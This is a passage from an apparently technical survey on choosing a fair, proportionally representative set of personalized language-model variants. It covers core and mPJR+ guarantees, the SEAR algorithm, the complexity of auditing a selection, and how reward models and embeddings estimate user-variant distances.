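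The provider could also avoid part of the conflict by offering more variants. In the six-user instance, a fourth variant would reduce every user's loss to zero. A provider could offer every variant from both a proportional selection and one with good average fit, for at most 2k in total. Chen and colleagues started from such a union on KDD and removed variants as long as the violation factor stayed within 1.2 times that of Local Capture and the k-means cost within 1.5 times that of k-means++. For k up to 10, they never needed more than three extra variants. However, they kept the quota at n/k even with the extra variants. If ten variants become thirteen and each user has an equal share in all of them, the quota falls from 10% to 7.7% of users, and the provider has to repeat the audit at the lower threshold.

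## Groups large enough for several variants

Under the core, a group the size of ten quotas can demand no more than a group the size of one quota. Chen and colleagues assume that users care only about their nearest variant, and argue that larger demands would therefore add nothing. Aziz and colleagues, who proposed SEAR, object that the core can leave a large group badly underrepresented. In their example, 10,000 users are at 0, 1,000 are at 1, and the provider may choose eleven variants. The users at 0 make up ten quotas, but the provider can satisfy the core by placing one variant at 0 and ten at 1.

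The objection also applies to the city with ten suburbs. Micha and Shah, and Li and colleagues, assumed that any reasonable notion of proportionality would give the city ten of the eleven parks. The core guarantees this only if the city's residents live far enough apart to want different parks. If they all lived at one address, a single park there would satisfy them all.

The same thing happens in the running example if the four users at 104 move to 100. Two users are then at 0, two at 20 and eight at 100. The candidates are still 0, 10, 20, 100, 102 and 104, the provider may choose three, and the quota is still four. The selection {0, 20, 100} is in the core because nobody has any loss. But the eight users at 100 have only one variant, though they are enough for two quotas, while the four users at 0 and 20 have two.

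### When a second nearby variant matters

If users only ever use their nearest variant, {0, 20, 100} gives a total loss of 0. Giving the majority a second variant, 102, would leave only one for the scattered users and raise the total loss to 40, without benefiting anyone. Kellerhals and Peters consider guarantees of several variants less sensible for ordinary clustering because such guarantees can force the provider to choose a variant that is nobody's favorite among those on offer.

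The objection is stronger when the number of variants matters in itself. One of Aziz and colleagues' examples is sortition, the random selection of citizens for a panel that makes decisions for the public. If the three chosen points are panel members with one vote each, {0, 20, 100} gives two thirds of the population one vote and the other third two votes, so the smaller group can outvote the larger. A slate of written views is similar if each view takes up a share of the reader's attention.

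Users with several tasks are a less clear case. Someone who wants terse help with code and patient explanations of medical results would benefit from two variants. But if the provider knows about both tasks, it can represent each as a separate point. Only the variant nearest each point then matters, so the core is enough. A guarantee of several nearby variants is more useful when the provider has only one point per user, because that point may hide differences between the user's tasks.

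### Proportionally Representative Fairness and mPJR

Aziz and colleagues' alternative, Proportionally Representative Fairness (PRF), entitles a group to a number of variants based on its size, within a distance based on how similar its members are. When variants can go anywhere, any group of at least ℓ quotas must have at least ℓ chosen variants that are each within distance y of some member, where y is the largest distance between any two members.

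This version doesn't suit a fixed list. The eight users at 100 are at distance 0 from one another, so they could demand two variants at exactly 100, but the list has only one. Aziz and colleagues therefore use a second version for fixed lists, based on the candidates that a group shares. Kellerhals and Peters showed that it is equivalent to metric proportional justified representation (mPJR):

If a group contains at least ℓ quotas of members, and ℓ candidates are each within distance r of every member, then at least ℓ of the chosen variants must each be within r of at least one member.

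In the example, variants 100 and 102 are both within 2 of all eight users in the majority. These users make up two quotas, so mPJR entitles them to two chosen variants within 2. The selection {0, 20, 100} contains only one, so it violates mPJR. Any selection that satisfies mPJR must include both 100 and 102. The scattered users are all within 10 of variant 10, so the third chosen variant must be within 10 of at least one of them, and 0, 10 and 20 all meet this requirement.

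The name comes from approval voting, in which voters approve or reject each candidate. A committee satisfies proportional justified representation (PJR) if, whenever a group of ℓ quotas of voters all approve the same ℓ candidates, at least ℓ committee members are each approved by someone in the group. Kellerhals and Peters translate such conditions into distances by treating each user as approving every candidate within a radius r. The metric version requires the selection to satisfy the voting condition for every r, so the provider doesn't need to decide how near a variant must be to count as acceptable.

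With ℓ = 1, the condition is called mJR. It requires that if a quota of users are all within r of some candidate, at least one of them has a chosen variant within r. The proof of Greedy Capture's bound uses only this property of the selection, so every selection that satisfies mJR is in the (1 + √2)-core. Kellerhals and Peters show that every such selection is also 2-individually fair if every user's position is a candidate, and is in the (γ, 2γ/(γ − 1))-transferable core for every γ > 1. Both bounds are better than those that follow from the (1 + √2)-core alone. The selection {0, 20, 100} satisfies mJR, so none of these guarantees ensures that the majority gets a second variant.

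### mPJR+: one shared candidate is enough

Under mPJR, a group has a claim to two variants only if its members share two nearby candidates. Suppose four users are at 0, five at 99 and three at 101. The candidates are 0, 98, 100 and 104, and the provider chooses {0, 98, 104}. All eight users at 99 and 101 are within 1 of candidate 100, but only one chosen variant, 98, is within 1 of any of them. mPJR does not entitle them to a second variant at that distance, because 100 is the only candidate they share. At a radius of 3 they also share 98, but two chosen variants, 98 and 104, are each within 3 of at least one of them.

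He, Vollen and Elkind (2026), in *Check, Please*, propose a stricter condition, mPJR+, which they adapt from approval voting. Take any unchosen candidate c and any group S of at least ℓ quotas, and let r be the distance from c to the farthest member of S. Then

at least ℓ chosen variants must each be within r of some member of S.

The group now needs to share only one candidate, c, that the provider has not selected. In the last example, the eight users share candidate 100, which was not selected. They are entitled to two variants within distance 1 and have only one, so {0, 98, 104} violates mPJR+. This selection is in the core, since only the three users at 101 would gain from variant 100.

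Every selection that satisfies mPJR+ also satisfies mPJR. If a selection violates mPJR, some group shares ℓ candidates within r but has fewer than ℓ chosen variants within r. At least one of the shared candidates is therefore unchosen, and taking it as c shows that the selection also violates mPJR+.

Both conditions count a variant if it is near any one member of the group, so the ℓ variants may each suit a different person. A stronger condition would require some member to have all ℓ nearby, but He and colleagues point out that in some instances no selection satisfies it.

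### SEAR: users with budgets

SEAR, the Spatial Expanding Approvals Rule, always finds a selection that satisfies mPJR+. Like Greedy Capture, it grows balls around the candidates, but users now pay for each variant:

1. Every user starts with a budget of 1. Each variant costs one quota, n/k.
2. The balls around all candidates grow at the same speed from radius 0.
3. When the users in an unchosen candidate's ball have at least n/k left between them, SEAR can choose that candidate. If there are several such candidates, it takes the one whose users have the most money left.
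4. The users in the chosen candidate's ball pay exactly n/k in total.
5. SEAR stops when it has chosen k variants.

The algorithm may divide the payment among the users in the ball in any way. With equal payments, it runs as follows on the example with eight users at 100, where each variant costs 4:

| Radius | Variant chosen | Payment | Left with the majority | Left with the scattered users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
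| 0 | 100 | 0.5 from each of the eight users at 100 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 102 | 0.5 from each of the same eight users | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 from each of the four scattered users | 0 | 0 |

The result is {10, 100, 102}, which satisfies mPJR+ and is also in the core.

SEAR always fills all k places. The users start with a total budget of n, and each variant uses n/k of it, so at least n/k remains as long as a place is free. Once the balls are large enough to contain every user, the remaining budget is enough to add another variant.

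He and colleagues prove that the result satisfies mPJR+ by following the money. Suppose a group of ℓ quotas is within r of an unchosen candidate c, but at most ℓ − 1 chosen variants are within r of any member. Up to radius r, the members can have paid only for those variants, since users pay only for variants whose balls have reached them. They have therefore spent at most ℓ − 1 quotas and have at least one quota left. All of them are in the ball around c, so SEAR would have chosen c before increasing the radius further. (It can't have stopped earlier with all places filled, because then nobody would have any money left.)

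This proof doesn't use the triangle inequality. SEAR therefore satisfies mPJR+ for any numbers that measure how badly each variant suits each user, even if they don't behave like distances. The α-core guarantee does need the triangle inequality.

### How SEAR differs from Greedy Capture

Greedy Capture opens variant 100 at radius 0 and captures all eight users there, although four would have been enough. Captured users no longer count towards opening another variant, so variant 102 never opens. At radius 10 the algorithm opens variant 10 and stops with {10, 100}. If the provider fills the remaining place with the variant that most reduces the total loss, it adds 0 or 20, and the majority still has only one variant. SEAR instead charges the eight users for one variant and leaves them enough budget for another.

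Greedy Capture therefore guarantees mJR but not mPJR. Aziz and colleagues note that rerunning it on the remaining candidates only sometimes fixes this.

For a fixed list, SEAR's selections are in the (1 + √2)-core, just like Greedy Capture's. The stronger guarantee therefore doesn't worsen the worst-case factor, but it can raise the total loss. In the example, SEAR's selection has a total loss of 40, while Greedy Capture's has a total loss of 20 once the provider fills the free place with 0 or 20.

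If variants can go anywhere, PRF alone guarantees only a factor of (3 + √17)/2, about 3.56. SEAR achieves a better factor of 3 when it considers only the users' positions. Kellerhals and Peters show that Greedy Capture also achieves 3 when run on the users' positions, which is better than the 4.83 obtained by doubling its general factor.

SEAR also gives an answer when the core is empty. In the instance with six users and six candidates, suppose it chooses x₃ at radius 2, and users a₁ and a₂ pay for it. User a₃ has 1 left, too little to buy a variant alone. The same happens in the other half, so one user in each half still has money. These two users are far apart, but once the balls are large enough, they can pool their money for the third variant. One half ends up with a single variant, and two users there could still halve their distances by switching to a candidate that wasn't chosen.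 This outcome violates the core but not mPJR+, because one of those two users is already at least as close to a chosen variant as the other is to that candidate.

SEAR takes roughly m · n · (log n + k) steps for m candidates. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reduces this to about m · n · log n with a variant of SEAR that chooses which simulated people a model should consult.

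### Gaining by hiding a preference

The budgets give users a reason to misreport what they like. Suppose there are four users and two variants to choose, so each variant costs 2. Users 1, 2 and 3 are at distance 1 from variant a, users 1 and 4 are at distance 1 from variant b, and all other distances are 2. SEAR chooses a first because the users near it have the most money. If those three users split the cost equally, user 1 has 1/3 left, so users 1 and 4 can't afford b at radius 1. At radius 2 every remaining candidate is affordable, and a tie-break may select some variant c instead of b.

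If user 1 pretends to be at distance 2 from a, users 2 and 3 pay for a by themselves. Users 1 and 4 still have their full budgets and buy b. User 1 then has both variants at distance 1 but has paid for only one.

Changing the payment rule or tie-break would not solve the problem in general. Aziz and colleagues prove that, even with two places, no algorithm for fixed lists can satisfy PRF and always prevent such manipulation. They count a manipulation as successful only if it shortens at least one of the user's sorted distances to the chosen variants and lengthens none. A user who cared only about the nearest variant would have gained nothing here, because a was available either way.

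### Why larger claims are harder to check

A provider may want to check a selection made another way, such as with k-means. To check for the core, it can count the users who would gain from each unchosen candidate. Counting isn't enough for mPJR or mPJR+, because adding a member to a group can weaken the group's complaint. The new member may be near a chosen variant that is far from everyone else in the group, and that variant then counts toward what the group already has.

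He and colleagues show this with six users and three places, so two users make a quota. All six users are at distance 1 from an unchosen candidate a. The chosen variant x₁ is at distance 1 from users 1 to 4, x₂ from user 5 and x₃ from user 6, and all other distances to the chosen variants are 2. Together, the six users are entitled to three variants within distance 1 and have all three. But users 1 to 4 are entitled to two and have only x₁. The check has to find this subgroup, and the number of possible subgroups grows exponentially with the number of users.

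He and colleagues prove that checking mPJR is coNP-complete. A violation is easy to confirm given the group, but unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always determine whether one exists. The proof turns approval votes into distances by placing each voter at distance 1 from the candidates they approve and 2 from all others. At any radius of at least 1 but less than 2, the candidates near a voter are then exactly the ones they approve. A fast check for mPJR would therefore also work for PJR, which is known to be coNP-complete to check.

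Checking mPJR+ takes polynomial time, even though the condition is stricter. For an unchosen candidate c and a radius r, consider any group S of users within r of c, and define

f(S) = number of chosen variants within r of some member of S − |S| / (n/k).

The selection violates mPJR+ exactly when f(S) is −1 or less for some choice of c, r and S. In the example above, users 1 to 4 have one nearby variant and make up two quotas, so f(S) = 1 − 2 = −1. The function f is submodular, which here means that a new member adds no more nearby variants to a large group than to a smaller group inside it. Polynomial-time algorithms can minimize such functions, but the provider would have to run one for up to m · n pairs of candidate and radius. The total time grows with at least the fourth power of the number of users, which is a trillion for a sample of 1,000 users.

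### Faster checks

He and colleagues give an exact check that is much faster when k is small. It goes through every subset Y of the chosen variants except the full set. For each Y, unchosen candidate c and radius r, it counts the users who are within r of c but not within r of any chosen variant outside Y. These users therefore have at most |Y| chosen variants within r between them. If they make up at least |Y| + 1 quotas, the selection violates mPJR+.

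This takes about 2ᵏ · m · n · log n steps. With five chosen variants there are only 31 subsets to try, so a provider with a few variants can check mPJR+ exactly. With 30 variants there would be about a billion subsets.

For larger k, He and colleagues propose checking only the tightest groups. For each unchosen candidate c and each ℓ, the check grows a ball around c until it contains ℓ quotas of users, then tests whether at least ℓ chosen variants are within the ball's radius of some user in it. The check takes O(mn log n + mnk) time. In the example with eight users at 100, it catches {0, 20, 100} because the ball around 102 reaches all eight at radius 2, and only one chosen variant is within 2 of them.

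Checking only the tightest groups can miss violations that involve a smaller group inside a ball. In the six-user instance, the ball around a takes in all six users at once, so users 1 to 4 are never checked as a separate group. The triangle inequality limits how severe a missed violation can be. A selection satisfies ρ-mPJR+ if it meets the condition with the allowed distance increased from r to ρ · r. Any selection that passes the check on the tightest groups with factor ρ satisfies (ρ + 2)-mPJR+ for all groups.

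To see why, take any group S of ℓ quotas within r of c. The tightest group of that size around c has a radius of at most r, and at least ℓ chosen variants are within ρ · r of some member of it. From any user i in S, one can reach each of these variants x by going to c, then to a member j of the tightest group who is near x, and then to x:

d(i, x) ≤ d(i, c) + d(c, j) + d(j, x) ≤ r + r + ρ · r = (ρ + 2) · r.

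A selection that passes the faster check with ρ = 1 therefore satisfies 3-mPJR+. In practice, the check seems to miss few violations. He and colleagues generated 20 to 100 points around four to six centers in a square and drew random selections of five. Depending on the number of points and centers, 10.3% to 49.4% of the selections satisfied mPJR+, and 10.5% to 54.4% passed the check.

They did not run either check on the output of standard clustering methods, but they give a constructed case in which k-means and k-median fail both checks. These methods fail for the same reason that they favored the sprawling suburb in the parks example.

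### Guarantees about the q nearest variants

mPJR+ guarantees a group enough nearby variants, but an individual member may be near only one of them. In their work on sortition, Ebadian and Micha instead assume that each user cares about the distance to their q-th nearest chosen variant. If q is 2, for example, a user is well served only when two variants are close.

Write d_q(i, X) for the distance from user i to the q-th nearest variant in X. A selection X is in the α-q-core if no group S of at least ℓ quotas can propose a set Y of between q and ℓ candidates such that

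α · d_q(i, Y) < d_q(i, X) for every user i in S.

With q = 1, this is the ordinary α-core. With q = 2, the eight users at 100 can block {0, 20, 100}. Their second-nearest variant is 80 away, and proposing {100, 102} would reduce that distance to 2, a 40-fold improvement. They have no such complaint against SEAR's selection, {10, 100, 102}.

Kellerhals and Peters prove that every selection satisfying mPJR is in the 5-q-core for every q simultaneously. In the proof, each member of a blocking group marks their q nearest candidates in the proposed set Y. A group of ℓ quotas makes q · ℓ quotas of marks on at most ℓ candidates, so some candidate gets marks from at least q quotas of users. These users are close enough to the same q candidates for mPJR to guarantee them q chosen variants nearby. For two of these users, the triangle inequality limits the improvement to factors of 3 + 2t and 3 + 2/t,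 where t depends on the instance, and the smaller factor is at most 5.

The same paper improves the analysis of Ebadian and Micha's algorithm, Fair Greedy Capture. This randomized version of Greedy Capture gives every person the same chance of selection, as a citizens' panel requires. However, its guarantee covers only one value of q, which the organizer must fix in advance.

| Method or condition | Candidates | Values of q covered | Factor for the q-core |
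|---|---|---|---|
| mPJR, for example by SEAR | any list | all at once | 5 |
| mPJR, for example by SEAR | a list that includes every user's position | all at once | 4 |
| Fair Greedy Capture | exactly the users' positions | one, fixed in advance | 3.56 |

Ebadian and Micha earlier proved a factor of about 5.70 for Fair Greedy Capture with q above 1. It is still unknown whether any factor in the table is the best possible.

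Kalaycı, Kempe and Kher count a user's distances to several nearest variants instead of only the q-th. When a group proposes t candidates, they add up the distances from every member to that member's t nearest chosen variants. As in the transferable core, one member's gain can offset another's loss, and the guarantee covers only groups somewhat larger than their claim requires. A group of γ · t quotas can reduce its total by at most a factor of 1 + 6.71 · γ/(γ − 1), which is about 14.4 for a group twice the necessary size (γ = 2).

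Kalaycı, Kempe and Kher's method achieves this without distances. It needs only each user's ranking of the candidates from nearest to farthest, and it increases the rank that users accept instead of a radius. They showed that it also guarantees a factor of 5.71 for the ordinary core, and that no method based on rankings alone can guarantee less than 2 + √5, about 4.24. In 2025, Kellerhals and Peters closed this gap by proving the method achieves 2 + √5. They also proved that selections satisfying the ranking version of PJR are in the q-core with a factor of 4 + √13, about 7.61, for all q at once. Using rankings instead of distances therefore weakens the worst-case guarantee from 2.41 to 4.24 for the nearest variant, and from 5 to 7.61 for the q-th nearest.

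## What distance between a user and a variant measures

All these guarantees, including the ones for rankings, assume that the distances between users and variants obey the triangle inequality. A city can measure how far each home is from a park, but the provider of a language model has to estimate distances from what people choose, write or rank. The guarantees are only as reliable as those estimates.

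### Rewards as distances

A personalized reward model predicts how much a particular user will like a particular response. Many such models factor the reward into two vectors of the same length, one for the response and one for the user. The predicted reward is their inner product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. If the entries stand for brevity and warmth, the model predicts that a user at (0.6, 0.8) will give a reward of 0.6 to a response at (1, 0), which is brief but not warm, and 0.8 to one at (0, 1), which is warm but not brief.

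Kraiczy and colleagues assume that every vector has length 1, as these do. Expanding the squared distance between a user u and a response v then gives

d² = |u|² + |v|² − 2(u · v) = 2 − 2 · reward, so reward = 1 − d²/2.

A perfect match has distance 0 and reward 1, and the worst possible match has distance 2 and reward −1.

A provider can use this formula to convert a guarantee about distance into one about reward. Suppose a selection is in the 2-core, and every member of a group that meets the quota is 0.3 away from the same unchosen variant. At least one member then has a chosen variant within 0.6. The unchosen variant would give this user a reward of 0.955, and the chosen one gives at least 0.82. The shortfall from a perfect reward can therefore grow from 0.045 to 0.18, a factor of 4, because the reward depends on the square of the distance. For Greedy Capture's factor of 2.414, the shortfall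 can grow by a factor of 5.83. Multiplying the distance by a given factor also lowers the reward more when the match is already poor. For example, doubling the distance from 0.6 to 1.2 lowers the reward from 0.82 to 0.28.

The distances so far are to single responses, but a variant answers every prompt. To measure a user's distance to a variant, the provider can take the user's distance to the variant's response on each of many typical prompts, square these distances, average the squares and take the square root. The result, D, obeys the triangle inequality, and the user's average reward is 1 − D²/2. Both hold even if the user wants different things on different prompts. If the provider averaged the variant's response vectors instead, the reward formula would no longer hold, because the average of unit vectors that point in different directions is shorter than 1.

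Unit length has a drawback, which is that no response can be better than another for everyone. Without that restriction, a more accurate response could have a longer vector. But distance then goes wrong: a user at (1, 0) gives a reward of 1 to a response at (1, 0) and 3 to one at (3, 0), yet is nearer to the first. One remedy is to add an extra coordinate that brings all response vectors to a common length L, and to set it to 0 for users. Then

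d² = |u|² + L² − 2 · reward,

and a higher reward always means a smaller distance. However, the ratios now depend on L, which is arbitrary. With L = 3, the better response is closer by a factor of 1.41, and with L = 10 by a factor of only 1.02. A provider could put any selection in the 1.1-core just by making L large enough. The exact core is safe from this, since it depends only on the order of the distances.

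The choice of L matters because comparisons do not settle it. Reward models usually learn from the Bradley–Terry formula, under which a user picks response A over response B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B)).

Adding 5 to all of a user's rewards changes none of these probabilities. We can infer differences between rewards from the data, but not how far the best reward is from perfect, which the α-core depends on.

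### How well reward models predict individual choices

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, give each user their own weights on two shared reward functions. They train the starting weights so that one small adjustment, based on a few of a new user's choices, is enough to fit the model to that user. They tested this on PRISM, a collection of conversations between people and language models, using 1,287 users with about six dialogues each. Their method predicted 65.3% of held-out choices, compared with 64.4% for a single model shared by all users. LoRe, a factored method from 2025, predicted 63.0%, so in this test it did worse than ignoring the differences between users. On summaries of Reddit posts, with 50 to 100 labeled pairs per user for training, the new method reached 69.6% and the shared model 67.8%.

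For the worst-predicted tenth of PRISM users, accuracy was about 38%, which is worse than guessing. Luck may explain much of this, since each user supplied few test comparisons. If a model were right 65% of the time for everyone and each user had ten test comparisons, the unluckiest tenth would still average about 37%.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) represents a user as a cloud of possible positions instead of a point. The cloud shrinks as more comparisons come in, and clearer comparisons count for more. Of two users with consistent tastes, the one with three comparisons had a much larger cloud than the one with nineteen. A third user, with ten comparisons, still had a fairly large cloud because their choices spread over five styles. With a smaller base model than Cai and colleagues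 used, this method predicted 61.8% of choices on PRISM, compared with 60.1% for a shared model. On a benchmark of simulated users with very diverse preferences, the figures were 95.3% and 90.4%.

For real users, then, knowing who is choosing adds only one or two percentage points. People may mostly agree about which response is better, or six dialogues may be too few to show where they differ. The provider would want to know which, because if people mostly agree, the users are close together and the choice of variants matters little.

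Models also make many errors on tests of personal taste. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best model tested, Gemini-3-Flash, had below 76% accuracy in every subject area. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that trained reward models reached a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings of personalized responses, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Trained annotators agreed only moderately with one another, so inconsistency in the ratings explains part of the shortfall.

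### Distances between texts

A provider could instead ask users to describe what they want and place their answers with a text embedding model, which puts texts with similar meanings close together. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) shows that this closeness often fails to reflect similarity in preferences. One of its examples is an opinion that something should be legal because religion has no place in politics. Changing "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place" reverses the opinion, but a standard embedding model gave the two versions a similarity of 0.87, compared with 0.82 for the original and a statement that made the same point in different words.

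To measure how common the problem is, they used 11 datasets from online deliberations and surveys, with 1,462 participants and topics from abortion to chatbot personalization. Each test uses a text written by a participant and two statements that the participant rated differently. The embedding passes if it places the preferred statement closer to the participant's text. Four standard embedding models passed 58% to 65% of these tests, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

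Even this modest success could be misleading, because people who share an opinion often share a vocabulary. Blair and colleagues built 875 hard triplets in which opinion and vocabulary conflict. For each triplet, GPT-4o rewrote a participant's text twice, once with the same opinion in new words and once with the opposite opinion in nearly the same words. On these triplets, the best standard model did no better than guessing, and the others usually chose the rewrite with the opposite opinion.

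They used the same conflict to retrain the models:

1. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote five opinions on each of 2,000 political and social issues.
2. GPT-4o rewrote a sample of these opinions in the two ways described above.
3. The researchers adjusted each embedding model to move the opinion closer to the version with the same stance than to the version with the same wording.

For the best model, 750 triplets and 46 training steps were enough. None of the training text came from the test datasets.

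| Embedding model | Participants' ratings, before → after | Hard triplets, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% → 68.6% | 48.3% → 80.0% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% → 63.0% | 26.7% → 78.7% |
| BGE-large | 59.2% → 61.1% | 6.3% → 32.8% |
| all-mpnet-base | 57.8% → 58.6% | 8.2% → 27.4% |

Blair and colleagues also prove why such triplets help. They split an embedding into a part that represents the person's stance and a remainder that represents wording and style. Ordinary similarity gives both parts a weight of 1. On hard triplets, the remainder favors the wrong statement on average, so the prediction error increases as the remainder's weight rises from 0. The error is a convex function of that weight, so it keeps increasing up to 1, and lowering the weight from 1 toward 0 reduces it. The researchers stopped training early because training for too long would push the weight below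 0, making shared wording count against a match. When they trained on triplets in which stance and wording agreed, accuracy on the hard ones rose only to 59.3%.

If participants have already voted on a topic, a simpler method does better. It leaves the embedding model unchanged and learns 20 combinations of the embedding coordinates, so that squared distance measured on those combinations predicts the votes. The method passed 77.6% of the tests on participants' ratings and 81.1% of the hard ones. About 50 labeled comparisons per topic were enough to beat the general retraining.

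The general retraining has two weaknesses for choosing model variants. On the survey about chatbot personalization, it lowered accuracy from 69.7% to 65.9%, though accuracy was almost unchanged when every participant was weighted equally. It also trains the embedding to disregard style, which is right when the variants differ in their values but not when they differ in style, such as a terse persona and a warm one.

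### Choosing from rankings alone

Instead of estimating distances, the provider can ask each user to rank the candidates. This method still assumes that distances exist, but nobody needs to know them. Kalayci, Kempe and Kher (2024), in *Proportional Representation in Metric Spaces and Low-Distortion Committee Selection*, gave the first guarantee from rankings alone, and Kellerhals and Peters proved the best possible factor, 2 + √5.

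Their proof requires that whenever all members of a group that meets the quota rank the same candidate among their top r, at least one of them has a chosen variant among their own top r. The Expanding Approvals Rule, the ranking method that Kalayci and colleagues used, ensures this.

Now suppose such a group would prefer an unchosen candidate y. Let i be the member who ranks y lowest, in place r. Some member j then has a chosen variant w in their top r. There are r candidates at least as close to i as y is, and j can reach any of them by going to y, then to i, then to the candidate. All r are therefore within d(j, y) + 2 · d(i, y) of j. Since w is one of the r candidates nearest to j, it can't be farther away than that. Writing t for d(i, y)/d(j, y),

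improvement of j ≤ 1 + 2t.

User i can reach w by going through y and j, so

d(i, w) ≤ d(i, y) + d(y, j) + d(j, w) ≤ 3 · d(i, y) + 2 · d(j, y),

and hence

improvement of i ≤ 3 + 2/t.

The smaller of the two bounds is largest when they are equal, which happens when t is the golden ratio, about 1.618. Both bounds are then 2 + √5.

Relying on rankings alone makes the factor larger and also rules out some guarantees entirely. Suppose there are four users, each at their own candidate, and three places. The users form two pairs that are far apart, with a distance of 1 within one pair and 0.001 within the other. The rankings don't show which pair is closer, because in both pairs each user ranks the other's position second. One user has to do without their own variant. If that user comes from the pair at distance 1, the total loss and the largest loss are both 1 instead of 0.001, and this ratio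 grows without limit as the shorter distance shrinks. *Constant-Factor Distortion Mechanisms for k-Committee Election* (2025) proves that, for three or more places, rankings allow no bound on this ratio for total distance. *Fair Committee Selection under Ordinal Preferences and Limited Cardinal Information* (2025) cites the corresponding result that no constant factor is possible for the worst-off user. The core avoids this problem because one dissatisfied user is too few to block.

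A provider choosing a single default variant can get both guarantees from a voting rule called Plurality Veto. Each candidate starts with one point for every user who ranks it first. The users then take turns removing a point from the candidate they like least among those that still have points. The candidate that loses the last point wins. Its total distance is at most three times the lowest possible, and Kellerhals and Peters show that no strict majority could gain by more than a factor of 2 + √5.

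### Does dissatisfaction obey the triangle inequality?

The inequality is a substantive claim about people. For two users and two variants, it implies

d(Ana, x) ≤ d(Ana, y) + d(Ben, y) + d(Ben, x).

Suppose Ben is easygoing and has a distance of at most 1 to every variant. Then no other user's distances to any two variants can differ by more than 2. One undemanding person would therefore limit how strongly everyone else can feel about the choice, which is absurd as psychology. Here is what can happen if the numbers break the rule:

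| | Variant x | Variant y |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100 | 1.1 |
| Ben | 1 | 0.1 |
| Cal | 1 | 100 |

The provider offers one variant and uses the Droop quota, so two users can block. Greedy Capture opens x at radius 1, for Ben and Cal. Ana and Ben would then both prefer y. Switching to y would cut Ben's distance by a factor of 10 and Ana's by more, so the guarantee of 2.414 fails. If the triangle inequality held, Ana could be at most 2.2 from x, and switching would cut her distance by at most a factor of 2.

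The inequality always holds in an embedding, but that doesn't mean it holds for users' actual preferences. Two responses that both suit Ben almost perfectly must be close together in the space, so the model has to predict that Ana likes them about equally, which is wrong because she dislikes one of them. The evidence that people's preferences behave like distances is mixed. When Blair and colleagues replaced distance with an inner product in their vote-based method, accuracy on participants' ratings barely changed (from 77.6% to 77.9%), but accuracy on the hard triplets fell from 81.1% to 73.3%.

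A provider can also choose its units badly by using the shortfall, 1 − reward, as its distance. Under the reward formula, the shortfall is half the squared distance, and squared distances violate the triangle inequality. For points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to 2. Greedy Capture would still make the same selection, since the balls would reach users in the same order, but the guaranteed factor would be 5.83.

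### Comparing one user's distance with another's

The α-core compares a user's distance to a new variant only with that same user's loss, so multiplying all of one user's distances by 5 changes nothing. But Greedy Capture, SEAR and mPJR+ compare one user's distances with another's. Greedy Capture opens a variant when enough users are within the same radius of it, and mPJR+ compares one member's distance to an unchosen candidate with another member's distance to a chosen one.

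Suppose users are at 0, 2 and 10 on a line, candidates are at 1 and 6, and the provider again offers one variant under the Droop quota. By mistake, it records the first user's distances at five times their true size:

| User at | Distance to variant 1 | Distance to variant 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, recorded as 5 | 6, recorded as 30 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 4 |

With the true distances, Greedy Capture opens variant 1 at radius 1, and this selection is in the core. With the recorded distances, it opens variant 6 at radius 4, before the ball around variant 1 appears to reach the first user. The users at 0 and 2 could then cut their true distances by factors of 6 and 4 by switching to variant 1. An audit would detect this even with the recorded distances, because the first user's distances to variants 6 and 1 are recorded as 30 and 5, and their ratio is still 6. A provider that doubts its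 scales should therefore audit the result of Greedy Capture instead of relying on the theorem.

The theorem weakens gradually. Suppose every recorded distance is between 1 and s times the true one. In the proof for Greedy Capture, the captured member i may now be up to s · d(j, y) from the chosen variant, where j is the member who appears farthest from y. Balancing the two users' bounds as before gives a factor of

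(1 + s + √(s² + 6s + 1)) / 2.

This is 2.414 for s = 1, about 3.56 for s = 2 and about 6.74 for s = 5.

Reward scales estimated from comparison data can easily be wrong. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a user who picks one response over another 90% of the time has a reward difference of 2.2, and one who picks it 60% of the time has a difference of 0.4. The second user may care less, or may care just as much but click carelessly. Making all vectors the same length removes these differences, but it also treats users who care little as if they cared as much as everyone else.

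Blair and colleagues mainly tested whether their embeddings rank statements correctly for each person, and they caution that absolute distances may not be calibrated. In one test across people, they pooled all participants' 0-to-6 ratings and correlated them with similarity in the embedding. Retraining raised the rank correlation from 0.25 to 0.39 on the chatbot survey, and from about 0.4 to between 0.54 and 0.61 on the two abortion surveys. These correlations are still low enough that a distance of 0.3 for one person could mean the same as 0.6 for another.

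Rankings avoid the problem, since they contain no scale. In the example, two of the three users rank variant 1 first, so the Expanding Approvals Rule chooses it whatever the recorded distances are.

### How errors create and hide coalitions

Errors that differ from one variant to another can mislead an audit too. In the running example, the four users at 100 have a distance of 0 to variant 100 and 2 to variant 102. If each estimate can be off by 1.1, these distances might appear as 1.1 and 0.9. Under the selection {10, 100, 104}, which is in the core, these users would then seem to want variant 102, and the audit would report a coalition that doesn't exist. Under {0, 20, 102}, the same errors would make the audit miss their real complaint.

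An error of up to ε can reverse a comparison only if the two estimated distances are within 2ε of each other. The provider can therefore count twice for each unchosen candidate. If the users who gain by more than 2ε on the estimates meet the quota, the coalition is real. If the quota is out of reach even after adding everyone whose estimates are within 2ε, there is no coalition. Between these cases, the provider needs better data. (For simulated people, Kraiczy and colleagues bound the effect of similar errors on mPJR+.)

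Reward models don't come with a known ε, only with an accuracy, and at current levels that is a serious problem for small quotas. Suppose a model judges whether each user would prefer an unchosen variant to their present one, and is wrong at random 35% of the time. If a share g of users would really prefer it, the model reports a share of

0.65 · g + 0.35 · (1 − g) = 0.35 + 0.3 · g.

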